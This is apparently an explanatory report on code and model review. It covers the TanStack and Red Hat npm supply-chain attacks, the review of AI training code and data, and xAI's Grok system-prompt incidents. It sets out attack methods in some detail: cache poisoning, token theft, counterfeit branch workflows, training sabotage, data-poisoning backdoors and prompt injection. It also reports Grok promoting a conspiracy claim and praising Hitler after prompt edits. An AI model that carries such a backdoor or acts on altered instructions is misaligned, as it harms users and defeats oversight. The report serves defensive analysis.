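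When a GitHub project uses trusted publishing, npm checks the repository and its owner, the workflow's filename and, if the maintainer has entered one, the name of a GitHub environment. It does not check the branch or the contents of the workflow file. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) suggests a stricter check, saying that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized".

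A maintainer who relies on this check makes two assumptions. One is that only trusted code runs inside the release workflow, which was false at TanStack. The other is that any workflow with the right filename is the release workflow, which was false at Red Hat.

### TanStack: untrusted code inside the release run

TanStack ran code from outside pull requests under the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger to measure how the changes would affect the size of its packages. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the workflow's author had seen the danger and given the job that ran this code a read-only token. But the token's limits did not apply to the cache, which the release workflow also used.

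On the morning of May 11, a stranger opened a pull request whose code saved altered files to the cache. The stranger then removed every change and closed the pull request about 40 minutes after opening it. TanStack's ordinary tests never ran on this code because they were waiting for a maintainer's approval, which the privileged trigger did not need.

That evening, a maintainer merged two unrelated pull requests into `main`. Each merge started the release workflow, which restored the altered files and ran them. The malicious code took the run's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, it published 84 versions of 42 packages, two for each. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that nobody had modified the release workflow itself.

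GitHub recorded both runs as failed because the malicious code had broken the project's tests. The workflow therefore skipped its publishing step, but the malicious code already had the token and did not need that step. TanStack considers the failure lucky, because an attacker who kept the tests passing might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The project had no alert of its own and learned of the attack from outside researchers within about half an hour. SLSA's contributors recommend an alert whenever a package appears during a failed run. This alert would be easy to add, but a more careful attacker could avoid triggering it.

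TanStack's review rule for `main` could not have prevented this, because the malicious code never entered the repository's source. TanStack noted in its postmortem that trusted publishing has "no per-publish review", so once a maintainer has set it up, any code that runs in the workflow can obtain a token and publish.

The malware also stole credentials from computers that installed the packages and used them to infect other packages that the victims maintained. SLSA reports that it spread to more than 170 packages. These included Mistral AI's client libraries on npm and PyPI. Mistral (2026) found that the incident involved an affected developer's device but not Mistral's infrastructure. The malicious code in the npm versions could not run because it referred to a missing file, but the PyPI version started a credential stealer whenever someone imported the library on Linux.

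The attack reached OpenAI through two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also contained OpenAI's app-signing certificates, so the company replaced them as a precaution. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its software or reached its users' data. OpenAI had been introducing two defences, a minimum age for new packages and a check of their provenance, but neither computer had the new configuration yet. The minimum age would have blocked a package that was minutes old, but the provenance check alone might not have, since the provenance was valid.

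TanStack afterwards removed the privileged trigger and pinned the third-party steps in its workflows. It also limited workflow changes to core maintainers, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. The project was more divided about closing its repositories to outside pull requests, because many maintainers start out by submitting one.

### Red Hat: the right filename on the wrong branch

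Red Hat's final bulletin, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), traces the attack to a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code on a developer's computer. The extension compromised a GitHub account, which attackers used from May 29 to add malicious code to Red Hat's repositories. Red Hat disclosed the attack on June 1. It identified 32 compromised packages, all libraries for the web interface of its Hybrid Cloud Console. No Red Hat product contained the compromised versions.

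BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reconstructs how the packages reached npm on June 1. The attackers pushed new side branches, each containing a counterfeit workflow with the same filename as the repository's real release workflow. GitHub ran the counterfeit as soon as it arrived, and npm accepted the packages it published. The nine branches the researchers recovered each existed for 1 to 73 seconds.

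The `main` branch accepted changes only through reviewed pull requests, but npm would accept a package from any branch, so the attackers could leave `main` alone and bypass review. BoostSecurity Labs quotes the researcher Adnan Khan's remark that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". (PATs are personal access tokens, which let programs act as a GitHub user.) His remark is fair for the default settings but too harsh on projects that also restrict which branch can publish.

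A project can add that restriction with a protected environment, which requires changing settings on both npm and GitHub, as Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains. On npm, the maintainer enters the name of an environment, such as `release`, and the identity token must then contain that name. On GitHub, an administrator allows only the protected branch to use that environment. The npm setting is not enough by itself, because a counterfeit workflow could name the same environment. As with the login company's registry password, an attacker who stole an administrator's account could still loosen the environment's rules first.

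BoostSecurity Labs inferred that Red Hat had not required an environment, because publishing from arbitrary branches succeeded. Red Hat's bulletin does not discuss this setting, although it mentions correcting the company's "push protection infrastructure". The gap also exists on PyPI, where trusted publishing likewise checks the repository, filename and optional environment. The documentation for a version of npm's command-line tool released after the attack still lists no option for requiring a branch.

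A later change to npm makes it easier to leave the gap open by accident. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a package can now have several trusted publishing configurations, and a token that matches any one of them is enough to publish. A maintainer who adds a strict configuration but keeps an old one without an environment therefore gains no protection.

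### What the provenance recorded

The provenance was accurate in both cases. In simplified form, the records for one malicious package from each attack contained:

| Field | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Package | `@tanstack/history` 1.161.9 | `@redhat-cloud-services/types` 3.6.1 |
| Repository | `TanStack/router` | `RedHatInsights/frontend-components` |
| Workflow | `release.yml` | `ci.yaml` |
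| Branch | `main` | `oidc-61fff775` |

Anyone who read the Red Hat record would have had reason to suspect the branch. The TanStack record, however, listed the same repository, workflow and branch as a legitimate release.

Several press reports said the TanStack packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, the highest build level. SLSA's contributors replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A platform that met Level 3's isolation requirements would have blocked this attack, because the stranger's code could not have altered the cache that the release build used.

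The contributors also argue that provenance records what happened in a build but not whether it was acceptable. If malicious code runs inside the legitimate workflow, the record can be completely accurate and still be no help to the person installing the package.

SLSA's contributors are right about the level, and their correction matters because it identifies a specific fix. But Level 3 would not have been enough to protect Red Hat, since an isolated builder would still have built whatever was on the attackers' branch. The press reports also reflect a real confusion about what provenance shows. BoostSecurity Labs compares provenance to the browser padlock, which showed that a connection was encrypted but which many people took to mean that the site was safe.

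Isolation can depend on how a project sets up its workflows as well as on the build platform. A GitHub project can reach Level 3 by having a shared workflow do the build, but it then has to trust whoever controls that workflow. As a smaller step, BoostSecurity Labs advises projects to let only the publishing job request an identity token. TanStack's tests ran in a job that had this permission, so the malicious code was able to take a token. The login company could similarly keep its registry password out of the build job.

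### Two policies for accepting a package

A company that installs outside packages can have a program check their provenance first. How much this achieves depends on the policy.

| Policy | What it requires | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid provenance | A genuine signature, a hash that matches the package, and the expected repository | Accepts | Accepts |
| Protected branch with review | All of the above, a protected release branch, and a trusted attestation that two people approved the recorded commit | Accepts if the commit has such an attestation | Rejects |

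The stricter policy rejects the Red Hat packages for two reasons: the branch was unprotected and nobody had reviewed the commit. It may accept the TanStack packages, because the recorded branch was `main` and the recorded commit was an ordinary merge. If two people had approved that merge and the platform had attested to it, the attestation would have described the source accurately, but the malicious code came from the cache.

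If TanStack issued no review attestations, the stricter policy would have rejected the malicious versions along with every legitimate TanStack release. Most outside packages would probably fail the policy too, because tools for issuing these attestations are still immature. A company could more easily apply the policy to packages it builds itself. For outside packages, it could start by checking the branch recorded in existing provenance, though it would have to find out which branches or tags each project releases from.

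A policy that accepted only builders known to meet Level 3 would also have blocked the TanStack packages, but again it would have blocked the project's legitimate releases too. SLSA's contributors acknowledge that few organisations can check every attestation for every dependency. They suggest that a trusted verifier check them and publish the result in a summary attestation.

### Staged publishing

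Consumer policies work only for the consumers who adopt them. npm's staged publishing instead puts a person between the pipeline and everyone who installs the package. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced its general release on May 22, eleven days after the TanStack attack. It has three steps:

1. The pipeline uploads the finished package to a queue, where nobody can install it yet.
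2. A maintainer inspects the package.
3. The maintainer approves it and passes a two-factor authentication check, and npm then publishes it.

Uploading to the queue needs no two-factor check, so pipelines can still run unattended, according to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026). The maintainer also has to block direct publishing by limiting the package's trusted publishing settings to staging. Settings created before May 20, 2026 automatically allow direct publishing, according to npm's *Trusted publishers*, so a project that adds the approval step but leaves an old setting unchanged is still open to an attack like TanStack's.

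BoostSecurity Labs believes staged publishing would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases. It could have stopped TanStack's too, if the maintainers had noticed dozens of packages in the queue after a failed run. Both projects would have had to turn on staged publishing, and Red Hat had only ten days between the feature's general release and June 1.

Staged publishing does not enforce two-party review. GitHub says any maintainer with publishing rights can approve a staged package and that it has added no new permission levels, so the same person could write a change, start the release and approve it. A company that wants a second person to approve releases has to make its own rule about who approves, or give publishing rights only to people who do not write the code.

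A maintainer may also approve a release too hastily. npm's *Staged publishing* describes a feature, still rolling out, that lets a maintainer approve up to 100 package versions with one two-factor check. This suits a family of packages as large as TanStack's, but one careless confirmation could release malicious versions of all 42 packages. The approval page lists only each package's name, version, publisher and hash, so the maintainer has to open the contents to find malicious code. In TanStack's case, the contents included an obfuscated file of about 2.3 MB that did not belong there.

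An approval is also only as trustworthy as the computer it comes from. During the Red Hat attack, BoostSecurity Labs raised the possibility, without evidence, that malware on the employee's machine could capture new credentials and two-factor prompts. GitHub recommends approving releases from a trusted device. That device should not be the one a developer uses to try out new editor extensions.

### Rebuilding and waiting

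An independent rebuilder could have exposed the TanStack attack by building the recorded commit on its own machines, without the altered cache. The resulting package would have been clean. If the build gives identical output every time, any difference between the rebuilt and published packages is a sign of tampering. If the output varies, consumers can still install the rebuilt package instead of the published one.

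Rebuilding is less certain to catch an attack like the one on Red Hat. The attackers had put their own code on the branch, so a rebuilder that used the commit and workflow named in the provenance might have reproduced the malicious package. To catch the attack, it would need to build only from protected branches. Rebuilding finds code added during the build, so it complements a branch check, which finds code added through an unreviewed commit.

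A simpler defense is to wait before adopting a new release. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security updates. In June, GitHub also announced that version 12 of npm's command-line tool would stop running packages' installation scripts by default. Both attacks used such scripts, though the infected Mistral library on PyPI did not need one because its malicious code ran when a program imported the library.

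A three-day delay would have kept Dependabot from proposing either set of malicious packages, because researchers found them within hours. It would not have helped in the event-stream attack, where the malicious dependency went unidentified for 46 days.

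## Reviewing training code and data at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Engineers usually know which version of an ordinary program they mean to release before they build it, but researchers who train AI models often have to run many versions of a training program to find out which is worth keeping. Google's deployment check relies on other controls instead of human review for this kind of experimental work.

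Google does not name these controls, but they could include measures like its weaker policies for jobs without sensitive data and its 18-month retention of source code, whether or not the code was submitted. A researcher could then run unreviewed code on non-sensitive data, and an investigator could still read that code a year later. This limits the damage from a bad experiment, but a model produced by one still needs another check before release.

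### Why experiments rarely go through review

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that its outputs match example data more closely. A researcher might try twenty learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, and throw away nineteen of the results. If a colleague had to approve every attempt, they would mostly be reviewing code that nobody would use again.

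Much of this work also leaves a poor record. Researchers often write code in notebooks, documents whose pieces they can run one at a time and in any order, so a saved notebook may not match what ran. They also launch jobs on shared machines from their own copies of the code, with unmerged edits. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), describes training as often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Because runs are long and expensive, many training libraries also let engineers feed new data or code into a run already under way. An approval at the start would not cover those additions.

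Researchers often start from a colleague's checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) instead of training from scratch. A flaw in one person's experiment can therefore spread to models that other people train.

A trained model is even harder to review than the training process. When an engineer edits a line of code, a colleague can compare the old line with the new one. Retraining a model can change billions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell from those changes what the model will now do. Chuvakin (2025) concludes in *Same same but also different* that manual review of models is impossible. Tests reveal some of a model's behavior but cover only a small fraction of its possible inputs.

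### A training run as a build

Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as a kind of build, with the model as its artifact. The comparison is useful because reviewers of ordinary software check the inputs to a build rather than the finished program. The same approach could work for models, but some inputs are much easier to review than others.

| Input | What a second person can review | What a hash and a recorded origin add |
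|---|---|---|
| Training code | Every changed line | Confirmation that the run used the approved version |
| Launch configuration, such as the learning rate | Every setting, though its effect may be hard to predict | Confirmation that nobody changed a setting before launch |
| Libraries | The source in principle, but usually only the choice of version | Confirmation that the installed copy is the chosen one |
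| Data collected beforehand | All of a small dataset, or a sample of a large one | Confirmation that the data has not changed since someone recorded its hash |
| Starting weights | Hardly anything except test results | Evidence of who trained them, and confirmation that they are unchanged |
| Data produced during the run | Only the code and models that produce it | Nothing in advance, because the data does not exist yet |

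The launch configuration is short but deserves close attention. In its 2025 guidance, *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives the example of a model that takes 80% of its training data from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who changed those percentages in the launch configuration could give a bad source far more influence without touching the data or the code. The coalition recommends keeping a tamper-evident record of the percentages and a manifest of each data source with its version and hash.

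The last row of the table matters for models that learn from ratings of their own answers. People or other models supply these ratings during training, so nobody can approve them beforehand. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend recording how the ratings were produced, since a malicious rater could encourage wrong answers.

A training run is also harder to check than an ordinary build, because repeating it would cost as much as the first run and might produce slightly different weights even if nobody tampered with either run. A verifier therefore relies more heavily on provenance records and on whoever made them.

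The coalition also notes that even if a training run's inputs are all approved, a malicious insider could alter a recently saved checkpoint and force the run to restart from it. This is possible if the insider can write to the checkpoint store, which only the training program should do. A company can restrict write access to the store, sign each checkpoint as the program saves it, and refuse to resume from one whose signature doesn't match.

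### Provenance and signatures for models

In 2024 Google was starting to issue signed provenance for its models. The record ties a model to the service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) that trained it. If an insider later overwrote the weights, Google could detect the mismatch with the record. Google was finding the higher SLSA build levels hard to reach because training takes a long time, uses a lot of hardware and is difficult to isolate.

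Chaudhuri and colleagues compare three ways to record what a run used:

- The libraries that load data and save models can log each use. This misses any data that a program reads another way.
- A company can search the low-level logs that record every file access. These are more complete, but it is often hard to work out which model or dataset a file belonged to.
- Each job can declare its inputs and outputs in a manifest and run in a sandbox that blocks everything else.

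Only the sandbox can keep an undeclared input out of the model, so of the three, only it could enforce an approval. It is also the most disruptive, since the company has to make every team run its jobs there.

Data provenance was less advanced. It recorded where training examples came from, but not yet whether anyone had tampered with them. Google was still deciding whether to record only a dataset's name or include every example in a cryptographic structure. The detailed version could show whether a particular document had been in the training data, but would be larger and take more work to produce.

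Model signing is further along. In April 2025 Google, working with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a library for signing models and checking that a model is exactly what its developer produced. This protects the model between training and use, when it may pass through several teams and storage systems. Google's guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. A model sabotaged during training would get a valid signature, much as TanStack's malicious packages got valid provenance.

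The signing library can sign checkpoints as well as the finished model. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, checkpoint signing was off by default in 2024 because the files can be huge and signing them adds delays. A team that kept the default would have no checkpoint signatures to stop a run from resuming with altered weights.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with model training. The company said the interference was malicious but had not affected its online services (TechNode, 2024). It also called rumors of losses in the millions of dollars exaggerated, though Rogelberg (2024) gave a figure of $10 million in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*.

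The intern, Keyu Tian, admitted part of the accusation in a podcast released in October 2026. He said he had used a program written by ChatGPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, but denied touching anyone else's experiments. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their work.

A very different account, signed by five former colleagues, appeared online less than 13 hours after the podcast. According to Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), they allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and affected two projects. They say Tian added random noise to the weights of a text model that the first project depended on, and that in the second he altered the copies of PyTorch, a widely used training library, installed on the team's machines. The resulting failures looked random, and staff in Beijing, Shanghai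 and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause.

ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) also gives the colleagues' account of how the team found out. On July 30, someone investigating a faulty job noticed altered PyTorch code on one machine. The login records, they said, showed only Tian and the machine's owner. The next day, the team found files in Tian's personal directory that they took to be sabotage code.

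ByteDance's findings go further than Tian's admissions but not as far as his colleagues' allegations. In an internal notice of November 2024, quoted in ifeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), the company accused him of writing and altering code to attack the team's training jobs, but only in June and July. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that the colleagues' technical claims come from one side only. Tian had not publicly answered them in detail by October 15, 2026.

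ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported, as relayed in ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. The court rejected the larger claim and the request for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The ruling on breach of contract does not establish whether the longer campaign took place.

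Both accounts suggest that controls were missing. If Tian's is right, one researcher could stop another's jobs, which the company could prevent by letting only a job's owner and a few administrators stop it. If the colleagues are right, the team also wrongly assumed that its installed libraries and shared weights were the originals. Requiring approval to merge code would not have covered a library that someone edited directly on a machine. The team could have run every job from a read-only container image and checked the hash of the weights before use. The colleagues say the first project's problem disappeared when a researcher downloaded fresh weights from their public source, so a hash check against that source could have revealed the alteration months earlier.

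Another Beijing case involved no change to code. Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer whose department had moved to new servers and told staff to stop using the old ones. In September 2024 he logged in to the old servers, where his password still worked, and entered a command to delete another department's models and training data. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal in June 2026.

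The company had told people they no longer had access but had not revoked their accounts. Doing so during the move would have stopped this engineer. For people who still need access, a company can keep backups that no one person can erase and require a second person to approve bulk deletions.

### Why reading the data is not enough

A second person can read every line of a training program but can't practically read every document in a large dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) measured how many malicious documents an attacker would need to give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size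 to a similar degree, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. If an attacker instead needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, those examples make up a smaller share of a larger dataset, and a reviewer is less likely to find them.

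Suppose a dataset contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads 10,000 chosen at random. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample is:

10,000 × 250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.0025

The reviewer therefore has about a 0.25% chance of seeing a poisoned document. To have a 50% chance, the reviewer would need to sample about 2.8 million documents. At one minute each, reading them would take more than 20 years of full-time work, and the reviewer would still have to recognise a poisoned document on sight. The experiments only tested models with up to 13 billion weights, so they don't establish that 250 documents would be enough for the largest commercial models. But even if an attacker needed 100 times as many, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 22% chance of including one.

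Reading the data works better for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If 250 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. The researchers found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share in fine-tuning too, but a reviewer is more likely to find the same number of them in a smaller dataset.

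For a large dataset, it is more useful for a second person to review the list of sources and the code that collects and filters the documents. The company then records a hash of the result so nobody can alter the stored copy unnoticed. The Coalition for Secure AI warns about datasets that contain web addresses instead of documents, because the owner of a page can change it later. The remedy is to store and hash the exact content, as with a workflow step that uses a movable tag.

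These measures stop one employee from slipping documents into an approved dataset, but they don't stop an outsider from publishing poisoned pages for the developer's software to collect. In that case, the data would be poisoned even though two people had approved the source and the hash matched. Developers also need filters and tests for hidden behavior, which are separate from two-party review.

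### A proposal: review the runs that lead to release

The following proposal bases the amount of review on what a run can affect, because requiring approval for every experiment would be too slow and requiring none would leave released models unprotected. It draws on the coalition's manifest and on Google's weaker rules for jobs without sensitive data, but it does not describe any company's actual practice.

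1. **Exploration.** Researchers may run any code without approval. Their jobs cannot read user data, change anyone else's work or produce a model for release. The system keeps a copy of the code each job ran.
2. **Shared inputs.** A second person approves any dataset, checkpoint or library image before other teams can use it. The system then stores it under its hash, and nobody can overwrite it.
3. **Release runs.** Two people approve the complete set of inputs before a run may produce a model for release.

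For a release run, the system can combine the inputs into a single value that both people sign:

*b* = H(H(code), H(configuration), H(data), H(weights), H(libraries))

Here H is a hash function. Changing any input, even one percentage in the data mixture, changes *b* and makes the approval invalid.

Suppose a researcher named Farah wants to improve a customer-support model. She fine-tunes it 40 times on invented conversations, without approval, and finds a method that works. She then cleans up the code, and her colleague Goran approves the pull request. The proposed release run uses the same starting weights and libraries as the previous one, but changes 300 lines of code and two settings and adds 2,000 example conversations.

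Goran reads the code and settings, checks where the conversations came from and reads 200 of them. Farah and Goran both sign *b*. A launch service that neither of them controls fetches the inputs, checks every hash and starts the run in a sandbox. When training finishes, the service signs the model together with *b*. An admission check later rejects any customer-support model that lacks either this record or the two approvals.

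If the run crashes overnight, the service may restart it from the last signed checkpoint without anyone's approval. If Farah wants to change the learning rate halfway through, she has to propose a new run that uses the checkpoint as its starting weights, and Goran has to approve it. The company could approve some adjustments in advance, such as lowering the learning rate within a fixed range, so that engineers don't have to wake a colleague for each one.

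The main drawback is likely to be repeated training. Farah's best experiment may already have produced a model good enough to release, but she has to train it again from approved inputs. This hardly matters for a small fine-tuning run. If a run takes months, the team should get approval before it starts, since a few hours of review would add little.

Hashing a large dataset is practical. A machine that processes one gigabyte per second would need about 28 hours for a 100-terabyte dataset, but 100 machines could finish in about 17 minutes, and the company only has to do this once for each version. It also has to store the old versions, which can be expensive and may conflict with a duty to delete personal data.

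Several gaps remain. If one of the 2,000 new conversations is malicious, Goran's sample has a 10% chance of including it. The starting weights may contain a backdoor from before the scheme began. A model from an unapproved experiment could also generate training data for an approved run, so the record for generated data has to include the name of the model that produced it, and that model needs approval. Whoever administers the launch service could forge its records, so changes to the service also need two people.

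The sabotage that former ByteDance employees describe disrupted research before there was anything to release, so reviewing only release runs would not have prevented it. Separating jobs from each other at the first level and protecting libraries and weights at the second are therefore as important as the final approval. Even with these protections, a researcher could fake an experiment's results and lead the team to choose a worse method.

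### What Google and Anthropic have said

According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Google's deployment check requires several people to review code changes and prevents one person from altering a production job's configuration alone. The check covers the software that runs a finished model but, because of an exception for iterative development, not necessarily the code that trained the model. Signed provenance would let Google link a model to its training code, but Google's 2024 paper describes that work as unfinished.

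In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sets stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. In October 2024, it added non-binding plans for mandatory review of production code, provenance for software packages, and security-team review of infrastructure changes.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported on the ASL-3 safeguards it had put in place for its more capable models. In repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure, it required signed commits, made particular teams responsible for critical files, and required additional reviews for some changes. It used its model Claude to assist with routine reviews. Employees needed a second person's authorization each time they accessed model weights, and outside companies that hosted the models had to have multi-party code review. Anthropic said it was still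 working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

These are substantial controls, but "additional reviews on some changes" is a weaker commitment than two-party review of every change. Anthropic also designed the ASL-3 security standard mainly to prevent the theft of weights. The standard excludes the risk from insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Researchers who train the company's main models would presumably be in that group. Review and signed commits would make it harder for one of them to sabotage a run, but the report gives little evidence of how well the controls would work against such a person.

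Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to include public safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its deployed models, and version 3.3 took effect that May. Its earlier plan for "production code" was ambiguous, because a company could reasonably apply that term only to the software that serves users. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance explicitly covers training. It calls for code review before training pipelines start, and treats any system that lets developers bring unreviewed local changes into "production-grade model training" as a significant insider risk.

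## Reviewing system prompts and serving configuration, 2025 to 2026

A developer can change a trained model's behavior within seconds without altering its weights. When someone sends a message, the software around the model adds instructions, chooses which version will answer, and may block the reply. Companies often keep the settings for this software outside the code repository, so branch protection doesn't apply to them.

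### What else decides a model's behavior

| Setting | What it controls | What one bad change could do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation | Make a chatbot hide facts or promote a political view |
| Sampling settings | How the software picks each word from the model's probabilities | Produce erratic or garbled answers |
| Routing | Which model version and servers handle a request | Send users to an untested version |
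| Safety filters | Separate programs that block certain requests or replies | Let through instructions for making a weapon |
| Feature flags | Switches that turn functions on or off without a new release | Disconnect a filter |

Some system prompts and serving settings are safety controls. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, lists system prompts and filters among the safeguards in its AI risk management framework (xAI, 2025). It uses the prompts to instruct its models to refuse dangerous requests and not to deceive users. The framework has no rule about who must approve a change to a prompt.

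Staff often edit such settings through a web console, which writes to a database that the servers reread every few seconds. This is useful when a model needs new information quickly. In August 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a notice in the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about events after the model's training data ended. But a console edit creates no commit, pull request or build, so it bypasses most of the controls that enforce two-party review. Google avoids this problem for its sensitive services by requiring staff to submit configuration the same way as code.

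### Grok's prompt, February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk's company xAI confirmed the instruction. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who blamed an employee for changing the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it as soon as it learned of the problem.

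These statements leave it unclear whether anyone reviewed the edit before it took effect. If reviewers could see prompt changes but not block them, xAI needed to require approval before deployment. If a reviewer had approved the edit without noticing what it did, the company needed to show changes more clearly.

The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the cause was an unauthorized change to the prompt for Grok's bot on X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the company wrote that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

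xAI also did not explain how they had got round the review. They might have used a console with direct access to the live prompt, an account on a bypass list, or a second account to approve the change. Each route needs a different fix, so outsiders could not judge whether the promised one was adequate. Some observers suspected political interference from the top of the company, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes long-standing questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had meddled with Grok's answers. That remains an inference, which xAI's account neither confirms nor rules out.

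### Old instructions return, July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into a user's home. PolitiFact reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had edited the prompt it published on GitHub. The new lines instructed Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to avoid making politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Willison (2025) guessed on July 10 that these lines were the cause.

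xAI gave a different explanation two days later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its statement that an update on July 7, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, had changed code "upstream" of the bot and added a set of deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. The company experimented with the instructions to find the ones at fault, and Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it tended to copy the hateful posts of users who provoked it.

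In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that this was "a bug, plain and simple". According to Jewish Insider, Lim blamed the software connecting Grok to X and said the underlying model was unaffected. That account is hard to reconcile with a July 12 post, quoted by Maginative, in which Musk said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. Both explanations may be partly right, because the old instructions could have triggered the behavior in a model that was unusually susceptible to it. Someone reviewing only the prompt could not have measured that susceptibility.

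xAI did not disclose whether a second person had approved the July update. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked whether the company had followed a different process from its usual one for the release of July 4. Even if someone did approve the July 7 code, the old instructions may not have been visible in the lines that changed. Reviewers would have needed to see the complete prompt that the code produced.

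A later incident, in August 2026, may have had a different kind of cause. Grok posted false accusations against Musk, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the bot's explanation was prompt injection, in which an outsider puts instructions into text that the model reads, such as a social media post. If that explanation is correct, requiring a second employee to approve prompts would not have prevented the incident.

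### Whether xAI kept its promises

| Promise | What is known about the result |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's prompts on GitHub (May 2025) | xAI did so, but the instructions it blamed in July had never appeared there |
| Stop employees from changing the prompt without review (May 2025) | xAI's framework of December 2025 does not describe such a control |
| Monitor Grok around the clock (May 2025) | In July, Grok posted offensive replies for hours before xAI switched it off |
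| Remove the old instructions, test more before release and publish the bot's new prompt (July 2025) | xAI told lawmakers it had removed them and added tests, and the bot's prompt was on GitHub by November |

The claim that xAI's monitoring failed in July is partly an inference. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* argues that the monitoring team xAI was supposed to have in place missed the faulty update overnight, and that users in Poland noticed the change in Grok first. xAI has said only that it saw the bad responses on the morning of July 8 and began investigating. It disabled the bot at 3:13 that afternoon.

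Publishing the prompts helped outsiders track changes. When xAI corrected two further faults in Grok 4 in mid-July, Willison (2025) could link to the exact edits and see that the company later added three words to one of them. But nothing ensured that the published files matched the ones on xAI's servers. Willison called the manual process for updating the repository "clearly not adequate" and suggested that xAI publish each prompt automatically when deploying it. An incomplete record can also mislead people, as it did when outsiders blamed the published edit for the July posts.

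The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found in November 2025 that, of eight companies, only xAI and Anthropic disclosed the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic's disclosure covered its website and mobile apps but not its API, and it left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report would record the prompt but would not be evidence that the servers use it.

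Users can't reliably learn a chatbot's prompt by asking for it, since the model can invent an answer or repeat an old prompt it found online. A company could attach an identifier for the approved prompt to each reply, so that users could compare replies and notice unannounced changes. Users would still have to trust the company's servers to report the correct identifier.

### Faults that nobody intended

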